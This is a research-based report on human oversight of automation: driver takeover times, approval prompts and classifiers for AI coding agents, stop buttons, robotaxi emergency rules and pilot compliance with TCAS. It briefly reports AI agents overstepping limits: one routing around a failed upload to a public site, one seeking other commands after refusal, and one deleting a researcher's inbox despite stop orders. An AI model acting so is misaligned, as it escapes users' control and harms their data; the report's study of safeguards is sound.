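Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on takeovers, in which a driver resumes control from an automated car. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. The people in the manufacturers' cars were presumably watching the road more closely than a commuter would, so the shorter average is a poor guide to ordinary use.

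Results from three of the experiments in the review show how much the circumstances matter.

| Drivers | Activity before the request | Traffic | Mean (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | Watching a video | Light | 1.88 | 0.80 |
| Young | None | Light | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Young | None | Heavy | 3.52 | 1.17 |
| Young | Reading | Light | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Older | Reading | Light | 4.33 | 1.84 |

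The first row comes from an experiment that combined a visual alert with vibration. With a visual alert alone, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds.

Takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers needing much longer than average, so a designer who plans for the mean will leave those drivers short of time. Drivers also need time to act after they take control. One experiment in the review found that they needed at least four seconds between taking over and reaching the hazard to keep collisions below a set rate. An older reader who is one standard deviation slower than average takes 6.17 seconds to take over, which would leave her 3.83 seconds if the hazard were ten seconds away when the takeover request came. These numbers come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ten seconds leaves little margin.

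More warning isn't always better. In one study, drivers with 3 seconds' warning took over in 2.07 seconds on average, while those with 11 seconds' warning used some of the extra time and took 3.47 seconds. That study recommended 15 seconds' warning, but drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the individual driver will take and add a buffer. That requires a reliable prediction, and the cameras and heart-rate sensors that might provide one are still at an early stage.

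*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone doesn't establish safety, and lists other measures such as steering, braking, sideways acceleration and the distance by which the car clears an obstacle. These measures can also mislead, because a driver who brakes violently may stay far from the obstacle and score well while putting her passengers or the car behind at risk. In a simulator experiment reported in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, especially with reflexive movements, but another factor had more effect on takeover quality.

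Takeovers are harder to time on real roads. With driver assistance, drivers often intervene without any request from the car, so researchers have no alert to measure from. The naturalistic driving study instead measures the time from the driver's first action to the moment the system disengages.

### What an approval request shows

A software agent usually faces no imminent hazard, so its user can take as long as she likes to decide, but she may have little information to use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that approval prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of problems and found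 that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some involved both).

Two surveys from 2026 asked developers how they handle such requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. Sixty-nine per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. One interviewee said careful approval "defeats the point of being faster", because he would have to click something every ten seconds.

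Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. They found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61 per cent) than among the rest (67 per cent). It was higher among those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who didn't (43 per cent). This second difference remained when the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how closely they reviewed prompts.

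People may overstate in surveys how carefully they review permission prompts. Usage records avoid that problem, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. To learn whether people catch harmful commands, testers have to plant some among the prompts.

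In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have blocked only six more.

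Anthropic sponsored the experiment and had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for its classifier as the new default. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers might be more careful with their own files. Even so, the drop from 17 to 5 per cent within sessions is good evidence that repeated prompts reduce attention.

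An independent experiment with ordinary users had a less extreme result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of these seven. The figure is 32 per cent if we exclude a phone call to confirm a flight, which nearly everybody allowed.

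Yan's participants decided whether they wanted something, while Anthropic's had to spot a danger in a technical command. This may explain much of the gap between the two experiments' results, though the experiments also differed in their users, tasks and number of prompts.

### What consent covers, and what silence means

A click on "approve" can authorise much more than the user intends. Anthropic found that 43 per cent of active users of its command-line tool had standing rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A user who adds such a rule while approving one harmless script has probably not considered the later scripts it will also allow. Like the consent record for payments described earlier, an approval should cover one action and its exact details.

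Refusals, by contrast, may cover too little. If a user refuses a command that deletes a folder, the agent may look for another command with the same effect. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. In an example from Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it, which a rule covering only the failed upload would not have done, and asked the user what to do next.

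A protocol must also define what happens if nobody answers. Under Regulation 157, the car stops if the driver doesn't respond. None of A2A's states, including "input required", has a time limit. For most actions, the agent should treat silence as a refusal, since otherwise a user who is asleep would count as having approved the request. But waiting can also do harm. If the shopping agent has booked a van and needs approval for the payment, the courier may release the van an hour later. The request should state the deadline and what the agent will do when it passes.

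An agent may keep acting after a person tells it to stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A language model has to interpret a stop order sent as a chat message just as it does any other text, and it may not process the message until its current step is over. A stop button is more reliable if separate software immediately blocks any new tool calls.

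Even then, the stop button can't take back requests the agent has already sent. Suppose the agent is deleting 200 emails one at a time and the user presses stop after 40. The blocking software can save about 160. If the agent has asked the mail server to delete all 200 in a single request, the server may finish the job anyway. The agent may also have started other programs or given work to other agents, and the button must stop those too. Afterwards, the user needs a list of what the agent completed, what it left half done and what might still be running.

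The right place to stop also depends on the task. An agent that has copied half a database can just stop, but one that has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another needs to finish the transfer or reverse it. Designers can mark the right stopping points in advance, much as Regulation 157 requires a manoeuvre rather than just a shutdown.

### Is a person a useful safeguard?

Supporters of human approval argue that only the user knows what she wanted. Wu and colleagues found that developers intervened most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), had chosen a poor approach (54) or was changing more than they had asked (51). Risky commands were a less common reason (34). Anthropic's data also show that people exercise judgement when asked a suitable question. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, against 3 per cent of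 individual permission requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

Critics reply that people are most needed to catch rare, serious mistakes at short notice, and that this is the job they do worst. This is another form of the National Academies' conundrum. If one in a thousand of an agent's requests is dangerous, the other 999 train the user to click "approve". The critics worry more that the approval step gives false reassurance, because a company can point to a person who approved the action even if she had no real chance of understanding it.

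Several designs try to meet both concerns, including asking less often and at better moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, noted that most agents let users confirm only at the end of a task. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of 30, the user discovers it 27 steps later, but a check after every tenth step would let her discover it after seven. They built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time to find and repair errors. In a trial with 48 people, tasks took 13.5 per cent less time with the intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

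But sending people fewer requests doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In another version of Yan's experiment, a language model approved eight actions itself and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. People still approved 46 per cent of those seven, compared with 40 per cent when they had to decide on every action.

Yan also let people set standing rules in advance, such as "never spend money", and this did worst of all. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67 per cent of the out-of-scope actions the assistant asked them about. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment wasn't designed to establish why. Some participants also joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

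The other main reply is to make mistakes less harmful. In more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy in Wu and colleagues' survey, respondents asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees relies on backups and version control to recover whatever an agent deletes. This works well for files but not for payments or published secrets, although an agent can hold an outgoing message for a minute so that the user can withdraw it.

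The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. People seem reasonably good at judging whether a plan is what they wanted but poor at spotting one bad command in a long series, so it makes sense to ask them about plans and have software enforce limits on individual actions. Interrupting a person is still worthwhile for a few irreversible actions, even if she may approve too readily, provided that nobody counts her approval as the only safeguard. The driver's task isn't divided in this way. If she is the only fallback, safety depends on a hurried takeover, so the car must be able to stop without her.

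### How to test a handover

A realistic handover test has people take control unexpectedly while they are busy with something else. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which a simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h while the driver did an n-back task, comparing each item in a sequence with one seen several items earlier. After a random 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, the car signaled the driver to take over, seven seconds before it would reach a collision ahead.

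The random timing stops drivers from predicting exactly when the request will come. But a driver who gets a request every minute still knows that another is coming, while on a real motorway she might go months without one. Strictly speaking, each participant can be surprised only once, so a test of surprise needs many participants, each with a long uneventful drive before the request. Anthropic followed this pattern in its experiment by planting one dangerous command per session and not telling the testers which behaviour it was measuring.

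Small studies often miss the slowest people. If one driver in a hundred needs more than ten seconds to take over, a study with 30 drivers has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. Studies should therefore report the number of people tested, the slowest times and any failures to respond, as well as the average. They should also report what happened after the takeover, such as how hard drivers braked and how close they came to other vehicles.

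For a software agent, the tester should mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count both the harmful requests that users approve and the ordinary ones they refuse. A user who refuses everything would catch every dangerous command but get no work done. Yan therefore measured how many of the required actions went ahead, which was 94 per cent when people decided on everything. The tester can also ask users immediately afterwards what they have just approved, because they may have clicked correctly by luck. To check for mode confusion in drivers, the tester can ask them at random moments who is currently driving.

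The remaining trials test what happens when a person doesn't respond to the system or tells it to stop. A participant can ignore the car's request while the tester checks where the car comes to rest and whether other traffic can avoid it. An agent's user can leave a request unanswered overnight. To test stop orders, the tester presses the stop button at many points in a task and counts every action that takes effect afterwards, including actions by programs the agent started. The tester then gives the agent's account of the unfinished work to somebody who wasn't watching and checks whether that person can safely complete or reverse the work.

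## Robotaxis and emergency crews

In the takeovers described in the previous section, a driver could take control of the car. A robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, has no driver and may be empty. A firefighter who needs one to back out of a street has to communicate that to its software, or to a company employee who may be in another state.

A human driver who turns a corner and finds a fire engine across the road can usually work out from the siren, the smoke, the hose on the ground and a firefighter's wave that he should reverse. If he gets it wrong, the firefighter can shout or knock on his window. Traffic law covers very little of this exchange. It is a hidden coupling of the kind described in the first section, and robotaxi developers have to reconstruct it from the outside.

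Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the most at stake. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported in July that Waymo was running driverless cars in 11 US cities, with four more to follow.

### Where the exchange can break

A robotaxi first has to notice an emergency scene. On 8 July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers of driverless systems about a pattern of interference with emergency crews. It had documented vehicles that drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026).

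Cones have also stopped robotaxis needlessly. In 2023, activists disabled robotaxis by putting cones on their bonnets, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing. A human driver would have got out and removed the cone. A vehicle can therefore drive past cones that close a road and also stop for one that means nothing. A test that checks only whether its cameras detect cones would miss both faults.

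The vehicle must next choose what to do, and the usual fallback is what engineers call a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a marked-up January draft of the state's rules, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car that stops in front of a fire station can meet this definition, because the definition covers the risk of a crash but not whether the car is blocking anyone.

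Stopping can block emergency crews, but moving can be worse, so neither "if in doubt, stop" nor "always clear the lane" is safe as a fixed rule. In August 2023, robotaxis run by Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. That October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

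If the vehicle can't resolve a situation, it can request help from a remote assistant. Under California's definitions, a remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, while a remote driver steers and brakes. Federal investigators have described a case in which a remote assistant wrongly told a robotaxi to pass a school bus. Senator Ed Markey (2026), who investigated these operations, wrote to NHTSA in March that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for remote assistants vary widely.

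The crew may also need to start the conversation, by phone or through a microphone in the car. If nobody answers, the last resort is to move the vehicle by hand or have it towed. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, which was objecting to Waymo's expansion, wrote that unplanned robotaxi stops seemed to last from minutes to hours. It suspected that most went unreported, since they happened late at night and many people wouldn't think to call 911 about a stationary car.

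### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a large power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began stopping in the road. The Assembly's paper reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, personally contacted Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

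The 1,593 stops are hard to interpret because one car may account for several, some cars may have been stuck in traffic, and the paper gives no figure for an ordinary day. By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, or over 33,000 a day. The number of stops is therefore large for one city on one day, but it doesn't mean that the whole fleet was immobilised.

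One robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic light is a nuisance, but hundreds waiting at the same time can block a fire engine's route, even if each is stopping as a precaution. They can also overload the company's remote assistants. Suppose a company has 40 assistants and each request takes one minute. The team can clear 40 requests a minute, which is plenty if 20 arrive. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a newly stopped car is behind 600 others and waits 15 minutes. These figures are invented, but waits will grow like this for any team of fixed size once requests arrive faster than it can clear them. Road tests with one car, or on an ordinary day, would never reach that point.

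If the same staff also answer the emergency line, a dispatcher's call competes for their time when a delay matters most. Controllers in Karlsruhe had a similar problem at Überlingen, when they tried eleven times to phone Zurich and could not get through. The mayor did reach someone in charge, but a fire captain is unlikely to have a direct number for the chief executive.

According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, and have since received an update that helps them understand traffic signals in a blackout. The update should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood could produce a different surge. Someone would also still need to answer calls from dispatchers, one of whom spent 53 minutes on hold.

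### What California now requires

Before the power cut, California had passed a law on this, Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024, in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. On 28 April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted regulations to implement it. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* covers vehicles in testing, and its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* covers vehicles in public service. The requirements on phone lines, voice links and exclusion zones have applied since 1 July 2026 to vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds when fully loaded, which includes robotaxis.

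| Rule | Gap it addresses | What the company must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a first responder interaction plan and review it at least once a year | Crews don't know how to approach, shut down or move the vehicle | The plan, and a new version of the training programme after each review |
| Answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds | Dispatchers wait on hold | A certification |
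| Let responders near the vehicle reach remote staff by voice within 30 seconds | Crews at the scene can't talk to anyone who controls it | A certification |
| Have remote staff who can stop the vehicle, let a responder move it, or move it as directed | Somebody answers but can't do anything | A certification |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message | More vehicles keep arriving | A certification, and set-up details for officials who ask |
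| Let police and firefighters use the override system, if the vehicle has one | Remote help is slow or unavailable | A certification, and training in how to use it |
| Train local responders regularly | Crews haven't read the plan | A course outline, with the dates and agencies |
| Design the system to detect and respond to emergency vehicles and responders | The vehicle enters a scene or blocks a crew | A certification |

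The last two rows come from the rules for driverless testing, a stage that a company must now complete before it can apply to carry the public.

The interaction plan is the closest thing to a written protocol between a robotaxi and a fire crew. It must explain how to tell whether the car is in self-driving mode and how to turn that mode off, how to check for passengers, how to cut the electrical power, and where rescuers can safely cut into the bodywork. It must also explain how to remove the car from the road, with or without help from remote staff. The company must update the plan in response to incidents, and must send the DMV and the highway patrol a revised version before materially changing how crews deal with the vehicle.

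Each company writes its own plan. The rules specify which topics the plan must cover but don't require a common procedure, so the way to shut down one company's car may not work on another's. Six companies have received permits for driverless testing in California, and a firefighter can't be expected to remember six sets of instructions during an emergency. A shared procedure would help firefighters, just as a published rule about passing on the left would help the delivery robots in their corridor.

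The 30-second rules address the 53-minute hold. They require a person with "situational awareness" of the vehicle to answer, so a recorded message is not enough. But they limit only the time taken to answer, so a company could answer in 20 seconds, take ten minutes to move the car, and still comply. A company that answers every call within 30 seconds on a quiet day may also fail to do so in the next power cut. To test for this, a tester would have to make dozens of calls at once while many cars were also requesting assistance.

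The rule on manual control is the weakest. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department's announcement, lists access to manual override systems among the requirements, but the regulation requires it only "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped with an override system". The January draft shows the same narrowing. An earlier version required the plan to explain how responders would move a vehicle if they couldn't contact remote staff, while the adopted version requires this only for vehicles with an override. The plan must still explain more generally how crews can remove a vehicle on their own, though without an override they may need a tow truck.

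### Two minutes to clear an area

A dispatcher who knows that a gas main has burst can set up an exclusion zone by sending each company one "emergency geofencing message" instead of phoning about each car as it turns up.

A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so a robotaxi half a mile from a burning building can arrive before its company has sent any direction. The zone therefore protects a scene mainly from later traffic, and the first cars to arrive still have to recognise the scene on their own.

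The regulation also sets no deadline for the cars to leave an avoidance area. It requires a company to "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes. The January draft had described an avoidance area as a place where driverless operation was prohibited until the public agency allowed it again. Companies and others objected that the draft went further than the law, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed the definition to match the statute. The department's press announcement still contains the stronger version, in which cars inside the area must leave, no others may enter, and the company may lose its permit if its cars break the restriction. A fire chief who read only the announcement would expect the street to be empty after two minutes, but the regulation only requires the company to have instructed its cars by then.

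There may be good reasons not to promise more. A car can't leave if a fire engine has blocked the only way out, and forcing it to try could make it drive onto a hose. The protocol then needs a rule for a car that can't comply, such as requiring it to pull to the kerb and report its position to the dispatcher.

The content of the message can also be misunderstood. The January draft let officials identify the place by a street address, an intersection, map coordinates or any other identifying information. "Fifth and Main" identifies a junction, but it doesn't specify whether the zone covers just the junction or the four blocks around it. Two companies could draw different boundaries while both acting in good faith. A simple interoperability test could expose these differences by sending the same message to every company and comparing the resulting maps.

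An agency must also sign up before using the system. Once an official gives notice, the company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the necessary details, so an agency that first gives notice during a wildfire may not get them in time.

Conflicting orders are the case that most resembles Überlingen. Suppose a police officer at the scene tells a remote assistant to keep a car where it is because an injured person is lying behind it. A minute later, a dispatcher who can't see the street orders every robotaxi out of the area. Both orders are authorised, and the provisions on voice calls and exclusion zones don't specify which prevails. The order from the person who can see the car should probably override the general message, but somebody has to write that rule into the fleet's software beforehand. The provisions also don't specify how remote staff should check that a caller is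 a police officer. Without a check, anybody with a convincing voice could move a car, but a check that takes a minute would delay the response to a genuine emergency.

### Certification without a drill

None of the provisions in the table requires a company to demonstrate its answer times, exclusion zones or override in an exercise with a real crew. Under most of them, the company instead certifies that the arrangement exists. This offers some assurance, because the person who signs the plans and reports in an application for public service does so under penalty of perjury. The DMV could also ask for a demonstration, since it must be satisfied that the company has done the necessary testing before it approves public service.

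The January draft would have required companies to describe how they used simulation, private roads or public roads to check that their vehicles respond correctly to emergency vehicles and to responders directing traffic, including the methods, results and number of tests. It would also have required companies to report the distances and positions at which a vehicle can recognise an emergency vehicle, and how it complies with people directing traffic. The adopted rules are much less demanding. They instead require a company to certify that it designed the system to notice emergency vehicles and crews at work and to react as the state's vehicle code requires.

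The draft called for tests of "all probable interactions", which has no obvious limit, and a company could have met the requirement with thousands of easy simulations. But readers could at least have seen how many tests involved a firefighter's hand signals and how many the vehicle failed, which they can't learn from a certification about design. Earlier wording also called for quarterly reviews of the training programme, while the final rules require yearly ones.

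On training, companies must report which agencies they have trained and when, but the rules don't ask how many of an agency's staff attended or whether they could stop a car afterwards. Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, have launched a free online course for police, firefighters and paramedics. FireRescue1 reports that it is self-paced and covers shutting the vehicle down and getting people out. (The next section looks at whether such training works.)

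Remote staff must now also be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop, follow responders' instructions and help them use the override if there is one. A remote assistant therefore can't overrule a fire captain. Assistants need a driving licence, but the DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign one counts, so they can work from abroad. That may be fine for most requests, but a tester should check whether somebody who has never seen an American fire scene understands one as quickly as a local driver would.

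Lawyers at Inside Global Tech think federal law could override some of the design requirements, including the two-way voice device, because NHTSA regulates how vehicles are built.

### The federal warning and the Texas rules

In its letter of 8 July, NHTSA described a vehicle that can't safely interact with first responders as a danger to the public, and called the failure to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency". Car engineers use that term for a hazard that arises because a system isn't good enough at its task, even though nothing has broken. NHTSA also rejected in advance the defence that emergency scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases".

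NHTSA is right about that. A single car may rarely meet a fire, but a fleet that drives all day in a big city will meet emergency vehicles often. Emergency scenes therefore belong in the ordinary test programme, alongside junctions and pedestrians.

The letter is weaker as evidence of how large the problem is. It refers to "multiple instances" but gives no number, dates, places or companies. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* described the details as pointing to Waymo, and Axios was certain that Waymo was the target. Because the letter doesn't identify any incidents, outsiders can't check whether the same fault caused several of them or whether a company has already fixed it.

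The letter also set no standard for developers to meet. NHTSA told them to put their resources into the problem and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. Some press reports described the July date as a deadline for the solutions themselves. NHTSA didn't ask for anything in writing or in public, so a company could respond fully without a fire department learning what the company had promised. NHTSA did say it would use its enforcement powers against developers who don't address significant safety concerns. When it announced the letter, the agency also said it had begun work on safety standards for automated vehicles. A standard with a defined emergency-scene test would do more than the meetings, because every company would have to pass the same test.

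Texas's approach is closer to California's. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that new state regulations would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, after robotaxis had blocked first responders. As in California, the value of a plan will depend on whether anyone tests it before an emergency.

### How common the problem is

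A list of incidents can't show how often robotaxis obstruct emergency crews, since a fleet that drives ten times as far can have more incidents even if it is safer. Dividing the count by miles driven would correct for this, but the published figures are hard to combine.

The Assembly's paper reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. It also reports 1,352 crashes in California. It would be badly misleading to combine these figures into a rate of 22 crashes per million miles, because the crash count appears to go back to 2021 and covers every company, including test cars with a driver aboard, while the mileage is only Waymo's since 2023. The count also includes minor bumps and crashes that other drivers caused.

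The national figures on severity are more reassuring. Since 2021, companies have reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries. The injuries were minor in 183 of those crashes and serious in seven. In the twelve months before the paper appeared, companies reported 927 crashes of all kinds.

Crash data also omit the delays that worry fire departments. If an ambulance spends four minutes behind a stationary robotaxi, the patient may be worse off even though nobody has crashed. A company could have an excellent crash record and still deserve NHTSA's letter. However, a few alarming videos of blocked fire engines don't show that robotaxis are more dangerous overall than human drivers, who also get in the way of ambulances.

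California's new reports on "vehicle immobilizations" should help. For each one, the company must state how long the car was stopped, how it tried to move the car, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with a scene, and whether other cars in the fleet stopped at the same time. But the definition covers only vehicles that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a street for 50 minutes and then drives off after advice from a remote assistant doesn't count. Since Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the power cut, many of the 1,593 stops might not have appeared in these reports.

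Even complete reports would be more useful if they measured obstructions per emergency scene rather than per mile. Suppose a fleet drives ten million miles, passes 2,000 emergency scenes and obstructs 20 of them. That is two obstructions per million miles, or one per hundred scenes. If the fleet then drives another ten million miles on roads where it meets no emergencies, the rate per mile halves but the rate per scene stays the same. The rate per scene is the one that matters to a fire chief. Fire departments already log the time and address of each call, so a city could estimate this rate by comparing those logs with the fleet's location records.

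## Training and rehearsal for the people involved

California's rules require robotaxi companies to report which emergency crews they have trained, but not whether the training worked. Aviation has better evidence, because radar records show how often pilots follow a TCAS resolution advisory in flight. Since 2003 the written rules have been clear that pilots should follow these advisories and never manoeuvre against them, and most airline pilots practise this in a simulator every year.

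### What the radar recorded

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of radar data from core Europe for EUROCONTROL, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and could compare the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed for 1,032 of them.

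| Class | What the aircraft was doing | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | Moving at the required vertical speed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | Moving in the right direction but too slowly | 24% | 17% |
| Opposite | Moving in the direction the advisory ruled out | 34% | 17% |
| Excessive | Moving faster than required | 5% | 11% |

In an example from *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), a presentation of early results, a "climb" advisory counts as followed if the pilot climbs at 1,200 to 2,200 feet a minute. A pilot who reaches 1,100 feet a minute has understood the instruction and begun to obey it, but the method counts the advisory as not followed, just as if the pilot had ignored it. That pilot may need practice at the manoeuvre, whereas one who ignored the advisory needs to be persuaded that the rule is right.

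The "opposite" class is even easier to misread, because most of the pilots in it probably did not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. About nine in ten cases in the class followed a "level off" advisory, which typically goes to an aircraft that is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned height. Yet IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international associations of pilots and controllers, warned that in 34 per cent of cases pilots "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction".

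Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. He takes the permitted five seconds to react, then slows the climb at the expected 0.25 g, or about 480 feet a minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute, so the method classes his response as opposite, even though it matches ICAO's pilot model and he levels off a second and a half later.

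Michalski and Drozdowski examined the "opposite" cases and found that most were late responses of this kind. Their earlier magazine article, *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), had described this class of response as pilots increasing their vertical speed when they should have reduced it.

They therefore added a second method, which allows for the reaction time and the aircraft's limited acceleration. After eight seconds it classes 55 per cent of responses as following the advisory, 31 per cent as weak, 9 per cent as no response, 4 per cent as excessive and only 1 per cent as opposite. After 12 seconds the share following is 54 per cent. The first method's jump from 38 to 55 per cent thus seems to come mainly from pilots who were already responding properly at eight seconds. (The two times also cover slightly different sets of flights, because some advisories ended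 in between.)

Extra time did little to help pilots who had not responded at all. Eight seconds after a "climb" advisory, 35 crews had not responded. For 13 of them, the advisory ended before the next check. At that check, 20 of the other 22 had still not responded, and two were moving the wrong way.

The results were worst for aircraft in level flight, as both aircraft were at Überlingen. TCAS issued advisories to climb or descend to 38 such crews. Two followed the advisory properly, 11 responded weakly, 24 did nothing and one went the wrong way. The sample is small, and radar can't show whether a crew was startled, confused or watching the other aircraft.

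### What pilots reported

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) describes an online survey that asked pilots why advisories aren't followed and drew 3,800 responses. Of the 1,321 pilots who had received an advisory in the previous five years and answered the follow-up questions, 194 (15 per cent) reported at least one that was impossible to follow or that the crew didn't follow precisely.

That 15 per cent is a share of pilots, although EUROCONTROL's poster *TCAS RA not followed* presents it as a share of advisories. The full study estimates that crews didn't follow about 229 of at least 2,048 advisories, or 11 per cent.

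Most of the gap between this figure and the radar results comes from weak responses, which make up about 4 per cent of advisories in the survey and 31 per cent on radar. The gap is smaller for the other failures. Pilots said they had done nothing in 46 per cent of the unfollowed cases and had moved the wrong way in 6 per cent. Together these make up about 6 per cent of all advisories, compared with 10 per cent by the second radar method. Pilots are likely to remember deciding to ignore an advisory, but they may never learn that they climbed a little too slowly, and so can't report it. The survey also covered 90 countries and depended on volunteers, some of whom were admitting to breaking a rule.

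When asked why they hadn't followed the advisory, 59 of 131 pilots (45 per cent) said they could see the other aircraft. Another 20 said the advisory had ended before they could act, 14 were close to the ground and 5 had contradictory instructions from a controller. EUROCONTROL thinks about 38 per cent of the cases might have been legitimate, since a pilot shouldn't follow a TCAS advisory to descend if that would mean hitting a hillside.

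Seeing the other aircraft is an understandable but poor reason to ignore a TCAS advisory. IFATCA warns pilots not to assume that the aircraft they see is the one on the TCAS display. Even if it is, its crew may be about to manoeuvre on the advice of their own TCAS. In one incident in EUROCONTROL's study, a crew ignored a "descend" advisory because the other aircraft was climbing below them and they believed descending towards it would increase the risk. They needed to know what TCAS takes into account and what they couldn't judge for themselves, since more practice at pushing the control column forward would not have changed that belief.

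### Surprise sessions and flight data

Drozdowski and Michalski counted one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would therefore receive one about every eight years, so he gets nearly all his practice in a simulator.

The survey suggests that it matters whether instructors warn pilots before a simulator exercise that it will include an advisory. Among pilots who had followed their advisory, 46 per cent said instructors gave this warning, compared with 58 per cent of those who had not followed theirs. A plausible explanation is that a warned pilot practises the manoeuvre but not the harder task of recognising an unexpected alarm and deciding within five seconds to obey it.

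EUROCONTROL's poster goes further and states that realistic sessions without warning reduce the likelihood of a missed response. The survey's 12-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but it can't establish this, because airlines that surprise their pilots may also train them better in other ways. The same problem applies to recent training. Blajev and Drozdowski report in their slides, *TCAS RA not followed*, that 75 per cent of pilots who followed their advisory had trained within the previous six months, compared with 64 per cent of those who didn't. To isolate the effect of surprise, an airline could assign crews at random to announced or unannounced sessions, then give all of them an unexpected advisory some months later.

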